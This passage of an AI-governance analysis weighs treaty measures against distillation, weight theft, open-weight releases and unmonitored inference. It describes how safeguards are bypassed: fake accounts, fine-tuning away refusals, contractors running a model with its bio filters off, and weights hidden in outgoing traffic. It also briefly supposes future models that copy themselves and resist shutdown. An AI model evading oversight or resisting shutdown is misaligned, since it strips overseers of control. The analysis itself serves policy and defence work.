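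A ban on large purchases would therefore have to be very strict to stop distillation, and even a looser one would affect many businesses. If a firm's 1,000 programmers each used a million tokens a day, the firm would use 4 billion tokens in four days. It makes more sense to use volume to decide which customers to question. Customers above some yearly total, counted across all their accounts and providers, could be required to register, state what they use the model for, and let inspectors check that they aren't training on its outputs without permission. That wouldn't catch a small group that spread its purchases over a long period, but it would prevent anyone from repeating Alibaba's campaign unnoticed.

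A treaty could limit who may use the few abilities that could do the most harm, instead of limiting how much they are used. For example, a company that tests hospital networks for weaknesses might get full access to a model's hacking skills on a supervised system, while the model refuses hacking requests from everyone else.

#### Audits

Inspectors would also need to know whether a provider's defences work. The published figures can't be compared, because Anthropic counts harvested tokens and OpenAI counts successful attempts, and each company designed its own test. A treaty body could run the same test on every provider. Its staff would pose as distillers, open accounts in several countries, and record how much they collected before the provider stopped them. They could then train a small student model on what they collected and apply some reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues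 have shown that a defence can look effective only because the test ended too early.

### Data and teachers beyond reach

Restricting access cannot recover data that distillers have already collected. Old conversations lose value as models improve during a race, but after a halt they keep most of their value, and their owners can copy and sell them. The damage would be smaller if little of this data came from the best models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases up to August, and only one of them, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The Alibaba campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were already behind the frontier by the time it ended. Good defences in the months before a halt could therefore matter more than equally good ones after it.

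Martindale describes obtaining logs through third parties as much harder to stop than direct extraction. A coding tool with real users is an ordinary customer and looks like one to the provider. A treaty could forbid the bulk sale of conversation logs, and some resellers would obey.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in access restrictions. They have no provider who could check customers or close accounts, and anyone who runs them can see their full output probabilities. Access rules can protect only the lead that the best closed model has over the best open one. If a developer published the weights of a frontier model just before the halt, these rules would have nothing left to protect.

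### The cost to ordinary research

In a post on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert objects to how companies and officials now talk about distillation. Lambert argues that people should call it abuse when someone uses fake identities or tricks an API into revealing hidden reasoning. Distillation itself is a standard technique. Ai2's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models, and most start-ups and research groups have probably done something similar. Lambert expects that broad rules would hurt Western academics and small companies, while Chinese labs would keep distilling anyway.

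It is also hard to define what a rule would forbid. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce examples, trains a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text, and then trains a new language model on that text. An inspector would need to decide whether the final model is distilled from GPT, and reasonable people could disagree.

The objection is stronger against a national ban on distillation than against a treaty that covers a short list of models. If both governments enforced the treaty, Chinese labs could not keep distilling the listed models. Researchers could still distil from every open model and from less capable closed models that are not on the list. Small student models often learn as well from a moderately good teacher model as from the best one, so many projects would lose little. The losses would fall on people who study the frontier models themselves,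 including safety researchers who need to read a model's reasoning. A treaty could give them supervised access, though small groups would find the paperwork harder than large companies would.

Lambert also reports the investor Kevin Xu's argument that American labs may benefit if Chinese labs rely on distillation, because labs that only copy never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. This argument would mostly stop applying under a treaty that restricted research everywhere, because nobody could lawfully take the lead and negotiators would only have to worry about how widely existing abilities spread.

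### Cooperation between the accuser and the accused

These duties would work only if the United States and China both enforced them, and the two countries are accusing each other over this subject. American agencies describe a campaign that Beijing probably knew about, while Chinese commentators see an attempt to hold China back. Under a treaty, China would have to police its own companies for the benefit of American ones, after a halt had fixed the American lead in place. China seems unlikely to agree to that without getting something in return.

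Lawful access to American models is the most natural thing to offer China. Anthropic refuses Chinese customers on national security grounds, which leaves them with resellers. If Chinese companies could buy the same services as American ones, under the same checks, they would have less need for fraudulent accounts, and Beijing would have a reason to close down the resellers. American officials would have to accept Chinese firms openly using the best American models, including for some purposes the officials dislike.

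The duties would also have to bind both sides. Chinese developers would have to hide the reasoning of their best closed models and report American customers who tried to copy those models. When they disputed who ran a distillation campaign, the two governments would need a body they both trusted to examine account records, because neither would punish its own companies on the word of a foreign competitor. Joint investigations of distillation would require more of the governments than the joint approval of training runs in MIRI's draft, since inspectors would read the records of private customers in both countries.

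## Securing model weights and limiting their release

Access rules work only while the developer controls every copy of a model's weights. A group that gets hold of the weights can run the model on its own chips and use its full output probabilities for distillation. It can also modify the model directly, and Google DeepMind (2025) notes that access to the weights is enough to remove most safeguards. A group with enough chips to run the model doesn't need to distil it.

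In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic was able to end the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it because the contractors never had the weights.

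*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would want weights more than anything else an AI company owns. Weights combine the results of all the computation, data and research that went into a model, and reproducing them would require all of these again. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and some computation for inference, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

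### How much hardware a copy needs

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The table shows how many chips it takes to hold the weights in memory. The H200 is a later Nvidia chip that calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

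| Size of the weights | H100s needed | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, typical of the top open models in Barnett's paper | 13 | 8 |
| 1.5 TB, Kimi K3.1 Pro at half a byte per parameter | 19 | 11 |
| 3 TB, Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter | 38 | 22 |

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities could therefore run most open models, though not Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sixteen H200s could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at half a byte per parameter, and they would still count as about 16 H100-equivalents if inspectors compare chips by computing speed. To keep the largest models off small clusters, a treaty would also need to limit total memory. Barnett mentions such a limit, but as a defence against training runs spread over many small sites.

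### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed security experts from government and AI companies and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
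| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strict control over who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
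| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The attackers SL4 is meant to stop can run such operations more than a hundred times a year, while those SL5 is meant to stop reserve their full effort for a handful of targets. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

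The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A treaty that required SL5 would therefore call for security that nobody has yet built or tested.

### Where the companies stand

Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect its weights from the most capable states, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document. In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic said its protections were meant to stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, nor about ten other groups with state-level resources.

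They also exclude "sophisticated insiders", by which Anthropic means anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Before May 2025, the exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, as Anthropic (2026) records in the history of its safety policy.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of the leading companies at roughly SL3. That looks generous for Anthropic, because SL3 should withstand disgruntled employees, and Anthropic excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's April 2026 framework sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. OpenAI's framework is harder to place on RAND's scale. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier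 Governance Framework for enterprises* describes encrypted weights, approval by several people and general corporate security standards.

Competition is one reason the companies haven't gone further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now presents SL4 as an industry-wide recommendation and has dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic argues that a company might fall behind if it were the only one to keep such commitments. That argument would be much weaker under a treaty that stopped the race and imposed the same security rules on everyone.

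How much the present gap matters to a treaty depends on who would steal the weights. The United States and China have the best state hackers, but they would also lead the treaty, and both already have capable models. A small hidden group is more likely to get weights from a criminal or an employee. States that stay outside the treaty may be the hardest case. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and such a state could use stolen weights without training a large model itself.

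### Building towards the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require. It is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only code that the company has tested and signed could run there. Each enclave would also have a physical limit on outgoing data, which should prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

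Much of this takes years to prepare. The buildings need shielding against eavesdropping on the signals that computers emit. The chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them, but today's chips don't fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and commercial chip makers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. A halt at the end of 2026 would come at least a year before any of this could be ready.

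The isolated network also prevents companies from serving paying customers, who need a connection to the model. RAND thought companies would need more research before they could serve the public at SL5. MIRI's draft lets people keep using models from before the halt, so negotiators would have to decide which of those models are dangerous enough to take off the market and secure.

#### Limits on outgoing data

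Larger models are harder to steal because their weights take longer to transfer. Copying 1 TB out of a company's systems takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. At 10 kilobytes per second it takes more than three years, which gives the company far more time to notice. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems.

But a company that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 TB, more than enough to hide a stolen model in. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both sides may be right about different models, because a strict limit is practical for a model that only a few hundred employees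 use but not for a popular commercial one.

For commercial models, a company can also check the outputs by rerunning a random sample of requests and seeing whether the model would plausibly have written the original answers. This could expose a thief who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic, but it wouldn't catch someone who carries the weights out on a drive.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them without stealing them. RAND points out that securing particular copies then no longer has any value.

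The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the best of them, at least at hacking, where it does about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Others include Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The blogger who summarised *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* thinks GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but cites no test results.

Each release of model weights can permanently raise the level of capability available to any hidden group. Whatever else a treaty restricts, a group can always use the best model ever published as a teacher and, if it has enough chips, as a base for further training. If governments had stopped all publication just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, hidden groups would probably have had to work with weaker models, such as Kimi K3, for as long as the treaty lasted.

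This is why Scher and colleagues tolerate the use of published models and try to prevent only large modifications, which take enough computation that inspectors might notice. A small modification, such as training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 10 million more tokens, takes only about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or two minutes on 16 H100s. That won't turn an average model into a frontier one, but it can change which requests the model refuses. Allowing use while restricting large modifications therefore does much more to limit capability than to preserve safeguards.

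It also relies on the published models being fairly safe to begin with. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, any that could substantially help to build such a model, and any that somebody could modify to do either. Under that definition, governments should judge an open model by what it could become after changes small enough to hide.

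### Whether to restrict releases before a halt

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights. In a published reply, Anthropic agreed that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But it disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It worried that in biology, attackers would gain more than defenders.

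Anthropic nevertheless opposes a ban on open weights. It argues that barring American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses. It wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide, so China would have to take part. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if its rivals' open models failed the tests, though it would gain more from a ban.

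Testing suits closed models better than open ones. If customers find a dangerous use that the testers missed, the developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can do neither. Tests at release can also understate what a model will be able to do once people build better scaffolds. Open models should therefore have to pass by a wider margin.

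A stronger objection to restricting releases is that it would keep power in the hands of a few companies. If nobody may train or publish a frontier model, the companies that have the best ones when the halt begins keep their position for as long as the treaty lasts. Outside researchers could study these models only on the companies' terms. A treaty could reduce this power by guaranteeing researchers access and controlling prices, but customers would still depend on companies that no newcomer could challenge.

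Withholding a model's weights does far more to limit the spread of its capabilities when a halt on training is near than when a race continues. In a race, it delays the spread by perhaps a few months, until another developer publishes an equally good model. If a halt comes first, the rival may never train that model, and withholding the weights could keep the capability scarce for years. However, developers can't know when a halt will come. Negotiations might even speed up publication, since a company about to lose the right to train better models may want to win users with the one it has.

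For this reason, governments serious about a treaty would do well to agree to freeze new releases of model weights when talks begin, and settle the treaty's details later. China would give up more under a freeze, because its developers publish their best models while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. It would presumably want something in return, such as the lawful access to American models that it now lacks. A short freeze covering only models more capable than the best already published would be easier to accept, and developers could continue to release smaller open models.

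### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A treaty could require companies to delete their most dangerous models, but Barnett explains that they couldn't prove to anyone else that they had done so. The naval powers of the 1920s could scrap a battleship and let others see that it was gone. Inspectors can watch a company erase a set of weights, but they can't tell from this whether other copies exist.

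A frontier model's weights usually exist in many copies, because developers train the model on many chips that hold multiple instances of the weights, and save checkpoints along the way. If 1,000 copies have existed and inspectors are 99.9 percent sure that each is gone, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are gone is only 37 percent. Tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would help, but someone might still have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider, and may also have the strongest reason to keep a copy.

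Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of hoping to remove them later. If a developer did train one, he would have governments immediately start watching the developer closely, but even that might be too late because someone could already have taken the weights.

Theft is as irreversible as publication and harder to detect. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A government could therefore sign a treaty believing a model was secure when a foreign agency or criminal group had copied it the year before. At least one model that was leading at the time, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly in incidents at Meta and Mistral. Security therefore has to be in place before the halt, and ideally before developers train the models it is meant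 to protect. Negotiators should allow for the possibility that copies of less well-guarded models already exist elsewhere.

### Whether a halt makes the weights easier to protect

In some ways a halt would make protection easier. The list of models to guard would stop growing, and companies could spend years on secure buildings and better chips without falling behind a rival. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that slow down work, and these would be much less disruptive if there were less frontier research to slow down. Some of the experts thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. This would be very hard for a company that is training its next model, but one that only runs old models might manage it.

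A halt would also remove one of attackers' present advantages by largely stopping AI models from improving. Anthropic expects theft to get harder to prevent partly because models are improving faster than defences. But it also expects weights to become more attractive to thieves as companies close other routes to the models' capabilities, for example by checking customers and blocking distillation. A treaty that closed those routes well would give thieves more reason to steal the weights.

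After a halt, the weights of the best models remain valuable to thieves, so their owners have to keep them secret for decades, and the risk of theft accumulates. If the chance of theft is 1 percent a year, the chance over thirty years is 26 percent. If five companies hold equally capable models with the same yearly risk, the chance that at least one loses its weights in that time is 78 percent. Both figures assume a constant yearly risk, but they suggest that a treaty should reduce the number of places that hold the most dangerous weights, as well as improve security at each one.

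Verification could itself put model weights at risk. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, and admit that inspections could leak sensitive information. The inspectors would include people from a rival state, working in the same buildings as the weights, whereas SL5 security relies on keeping almost everyone away from the hardware that holds them. Companies could reduce this conflict between inspection and security by moving the most dangerous weights to storage and letting inspectors examine only the chips that run other models. They would then have to convince the inspectors that the stored weights were not in use somewhere else.

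However, the weights may not need to stay secret for as long as the treaty lasts. Secrecy matters only while stealing a model is easier than building an equally good one. If training kept getting cheaper at its recent pace, a group could match a frontier model within a few years, and old weights would lose much of their value to a thief. The weights would need protection for decades only if the restrictions on research slowed that progress.

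Those restrictions depend on keeping a company's methods secret, and methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways they could leak. Methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A company could keep its weights secure and still lose the methods behind them when its researchers leave for other jobs.

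## Monitoring the use of models when limits on training are not enough

If a very dangerous model spreads through theft or a developer's carelessness, a compute cap gives no protection against it, because people can do harm with it without training anything. A treaty would then have to control inference, the running of existing models.

The models that Barnett calls "catastrophically dangerous" would require monitoring of their use. These include models that could help build a dangerous model or be modified into one. His definition doesn't specify how much modification to consider. Almost any base model would qualify with enough further training, so a treaty would have to limit how much counts, for example to the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training.

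Barnett would leave inference on existing models alone because he thinks those models don't meet his definition. That position is harder to defend now than when his paper appeared in August 2026, because models have since broken into AISI's hardest simulated network and found flaws in widely used cryptography.

### Why inference is harder to control than training

A frontier training run needs a very large cluster for weeks or months, so inspectors need to find only one site to stop it. Once the model is trained, 13 H100s can hold a typical set of weights, and a site with 100,000 H100s has room for about 7,700 copies. To stop people from using the model, inspectors would have to find every 13-chip cluster that runs it. They would also have less time, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took little more than five hours.

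A few overlooked chips can defeat a ban on inference, though they hardly matter to a cap on training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say inference is difficult to monitor because inspectors must know about all of it.

The best ways to verify a training cap don't help much with monitoring how models are used. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only generate text, so Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of chips, such as 128 per group, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. An inspector who checks the cables can be fairly confident that the groups aren't jointly training a large model, but can't tell what the models running on them are writing.

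The difficulty also depends on who has the weights. If only the developer has them, governments can watch the developer. If a limited group has them, the authorities might stop further copying, though Barnett thinks they would struggle to verify their success. If anyone can download them and they fit on an unmonitored cluster, he thinks stopping people from running the model is effectively impossible. He also discusses future models that could copy themselves to new servers and resist being shut down. He cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but doubts that even these would be enough.

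### Looking for forbidden work

One option is to let people run a dangerous model but monitor how they use it. Software scans the prompts and answers, and flags or blocks work on topics such as biological weapons or better training methods. AI companies already do some of this.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods for monitoring and controlling inference. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These include usage records, customer accounts, output filters and ways to shut off a deployment. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

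A high rating means only that the technology is in use. Ansari separately assesses the methods against twelve kinds of adversary, who differ in resources and in whether they develop, deploy, use or modify the model. Output filters are adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against the other five. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. To police one another under a treaty, governments would need different tools from these, which let a company police its customers.

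The forbidden work would also be hard to define. A request to make a training program run faster looks much the same whether the program is for weather forecasts or a better language model. A careful group could split its research into small programming tasks that look harmless, and flagging all such tasks would mean reviewing a large share of the world's software development.

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. In 2024, they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of that time. But anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

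Monitoring the use of models is the option that intrudes most on privacy. An inspector can check a training run without learning anything about the people who will use the model, but checks on inference involve those people's medical questions, legal problems and business plans. Providers already store some of this material. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain models such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. Inspectors who wanted to catch a slow research project would probably ask for longer storage and fewer exemptions.

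A treaty could also give foreign governments access to users' conversations with AI models. Scher and colleagues say verifiers should collect only the information they need, but their draft also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, unfiltered. That may be acceptable for chip records. If the body also received conversation logs, each government could read what the other's citizens had asked. To prevent this, the logs would have to stay with the provider, where software would report only suspected violations.

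### Allowing only approved models

Inspectors could instead check which model is running without examining what people use it for. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how the model can run inside a protected part of the hardware, which computes a short fingerprint of the weights at startup and signs it. An inspector compares this with the fingerprint of the approved model. If anyone has changed even one weight, the two won't match. The user's input stays inside the protected hardware, and the inspector sees only a fingerprint of that input.

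*KNOX* (2026) applies the same check to systems of several models, in which one plans, another acts and a third judges whether the actions follow the rules. Inspectors can then confirm that nobody has replaced the judge with a more lenient model.

This option intrudes far less on users' privacy, but it works only if the approved models are safe for anyone to use. Checking a fingerprint can confirm that a hospital is running an approved model, but wouldn't reveal an employee using that model to plan an attack. The list would also be hard to maintain, because fine-tuning a model creates new weights with a new fingerprint. Somebody would have to test and approve each version, or companies would have to give up fine-tuning.

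Ansari expects protected hardware to be in use for this purpose in two or three years. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already have the basic features, but none of the four providers in the survey offers them to customers who use its models over the internet. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer would depend less on trusted hardware, but Ansari puts them five to ten years away. Both estimates are for ordinary commercial development, but a treaty would need versions that resist a government with physical access to the chips.

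Rerunning a sample of requests can help expose weight theft, and it could also show inspectors which model is running. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this works only if the server doing the rerunning is trustworthy. That server can be slow and run simple code, which makes it easier to secure than the machines that serve customers, and independent teams could each operate one. Under a treaty, the United States and China could each have one. But each server would need a copy of the weights, so there would be more places to steal them from.

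Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for better technology until that technology exists. They consider it promising to keep a model's weights inside one very secure data centre and monitor that site closely. This could start soon for a model that has never left its developer's servers, but it would do nothing about a model that is already public.

### Bringing small clusters under control

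Neither kind of check works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. Under the memory rule, owners would have to declare 16 H200s, or any cluster that could hold all of Kimi K3.1 Pro in its chips' memory. But a cluster holding a typical open model of 1,000 gigabytes could stay undeclared.

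Lowering the memory limit to 900 gigabytes would cover that model too, but not a small model distilled from it. A student model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter and fits on one gaming chip. If a student that small were dangerous, a limit on cluster size could keep it from people only if it also covered home computers.

Chips could enforce a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses "offline licensing", in which a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops until an authority renews its licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, and manufacturers could add the feature to existing chips through a software update, perhaps after less than a year of research. However, this version would be easy to tamper with, and owners could refuse the update.

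A licence that counts operations is also better suited to training than to inference. A single H100 running at half speed for a week performs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is enough for a model with 32 billion active parameters to generate up to 9 billion tokens, far more than an attack on a company's network would take. Any licence that allowed enough computation for a small business would therefore also allow enough for a criminal to carry out such an attack.

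Barnett therefore seems right that never training a dangerous model would be much cheaper than containing one. That advice comes too late for models that already exist, but governments could still tightly control a closed model held on a few guarded sites. With a published model, they could mainly control large-scale use.

### What treaty proposals allow for existing models

Treaty proposals differ on how to treat models from before the halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) takes the strictest approach. States would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Read literally, this would make it illegal to keep a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. States would also prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example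 by withdrawing online access to it.

A treaty could ban possession of models to prevent misuse, but inspectors couldn't verify that owners had deleted their copies. The ban would also miss many distilled models. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter student model on 5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Miotti's treaty would regulate such a model but not ban it, even if its teacher model were illegal.

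MIRI's draft permits the use of old models but limits their further training. Al Ramiah and colleagues concentrate on stopping new training runs, but they also propose "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody can run it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. This would take one to five years of research and wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model. It also wouldn't protect weights that already exist in unencrypted form.

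In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a compute cap should end and assumes that people would probably still be free to use models at least as powerful as today's.

Under a still more permissive treaty, governments could have the best models' weights published when the halt began and let each team fine-tune them every year with a hundredth of the original training computation. Businesses could keep building better products, and a few companies would no longer control the best models. For GPT-6 Astra, though, a hundredth is about 10²⁵ FLOP a year, a hundred times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft and ten times its cap on entirely new models, so the best models would probably keep improving. A smaller allowance could fix this, but nobody could withdraw the weights once they were published.

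| Proposal | Models from before the halt | Main aim | Duration | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No possession or use above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prevent both uncontrolled AI and misuse | Open-ended, with yearly reviews | An international agency has compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Use allowed, further training limited | Prevent superintelligence | Unlimited, possibly decades, with reviews every three years | The United States and China agree that development is safe enough |
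| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Mostly unaffected | Prevent uncontrollable AI | Temporary | Authorities license more computation as they judge the risk to be lower |
| Finke | Use probably unrestricted | Prepare for rogue AI, misuse and harm to society | Five years at first | Members agree on conditions for raising the cap, extend the treaty by two years, or end it |
| Published frontier weights | Anyone may download and adapt them | Prevent superintelligence at a low economic cost | As long as the cap lasts | Governments can lift the cap but can't withdraw the weights |

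### Which treaties can tolerate copies

A treaty against superintelligence would still be working even if a thousand hidden groups had perfect copies of the best model, as long as the copies couldn't help to build anything better, whereas a treaty against misuse would already have failed. Negotiators who want only to prevent superintelligence can therefore accept a good deal of distillation and theft. Preventing misuse as well requires all the controls on access, weights and inference, and even these can't do much about published models.

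This distinction disappears if the copies can do AI research, because inspectors would enforce the research ban largely by watching people. Barnett also expects companies to be especially tempted to build such models, because they are less obviously dangerous than a model that can design a weapon.

MIRI's lenient treatment of inference assumes that models can't do much research. That seemed true to Scher and colleagues in August 2025. It is less certain now because OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two- to four-hour research tasks they are given, though models still can't replace a research team.

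The draft bans research into better training methods, whether people or AI models do it, but even in declared data centres, inspectors check the chips mainly for forbidden training. A company could therefore have an old model do this research and still pass every inspection.

Monitoring large clusters would help most with models used for AI research. One copy of a model can be enough for a cyberattack, but a serious research programme would use many copies, as well as chips for experiments. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become dangerous only with very long inference, which may be feasible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor. A treaty could require any model with strong research skills to run only at declared sites, with software that checks for AI research. Small hidden groups would escape this rule, but their shortage of chips would slow them down.

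### How long the restrictions last

A treaty against superintelligence has to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has had years of success. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI. They think five years may be too short and want a treaty that can last much longer if necessary.

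Finke recommends five years partly because nobody can yet specify the right conditions for ending a halt. He surveys comparable nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties, and none lists specific criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. He proposes that a new organisation work out the conditions during the five years. A fixed date is easy to verify but is little indication of whether the danger has passed, and Finke warns that developers who expect the cap to end could spend the last years preparing for a rush.

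Controls on copying can be weaker under a short treaty. If the halt slowed catch-up progress to about threefold a year, a group would need more than five years to match a frontier model within the cap, and Finke's first period would be over by then. If the treaty lasted for decades, groups that had caught up in this way would be a problem for most of that time.

The proposals also differ on how a country can leave. Miotti requires six months' notice. Finke recommends four, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if an outside country started to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing country must also give up or disable its large AI clusters so that it can't run dangerous models or train new ones. The cluster requirement protects members much more than the longer notice does, because a country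 that kept 100,000 H100s could repeat a frontier training run in about two months.

Finke considers lifting restrictions if AI causes few harmful incidents, a condition that would depend on how far copies had spread. A database he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. If copies spread during a halt, attacks with old models could keep the count high even while researchers learned to build new models safely. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. A low count would be weak evidence that ending the halt was safe, since models trained afterward could be dangerous in ways that the old ones never were.
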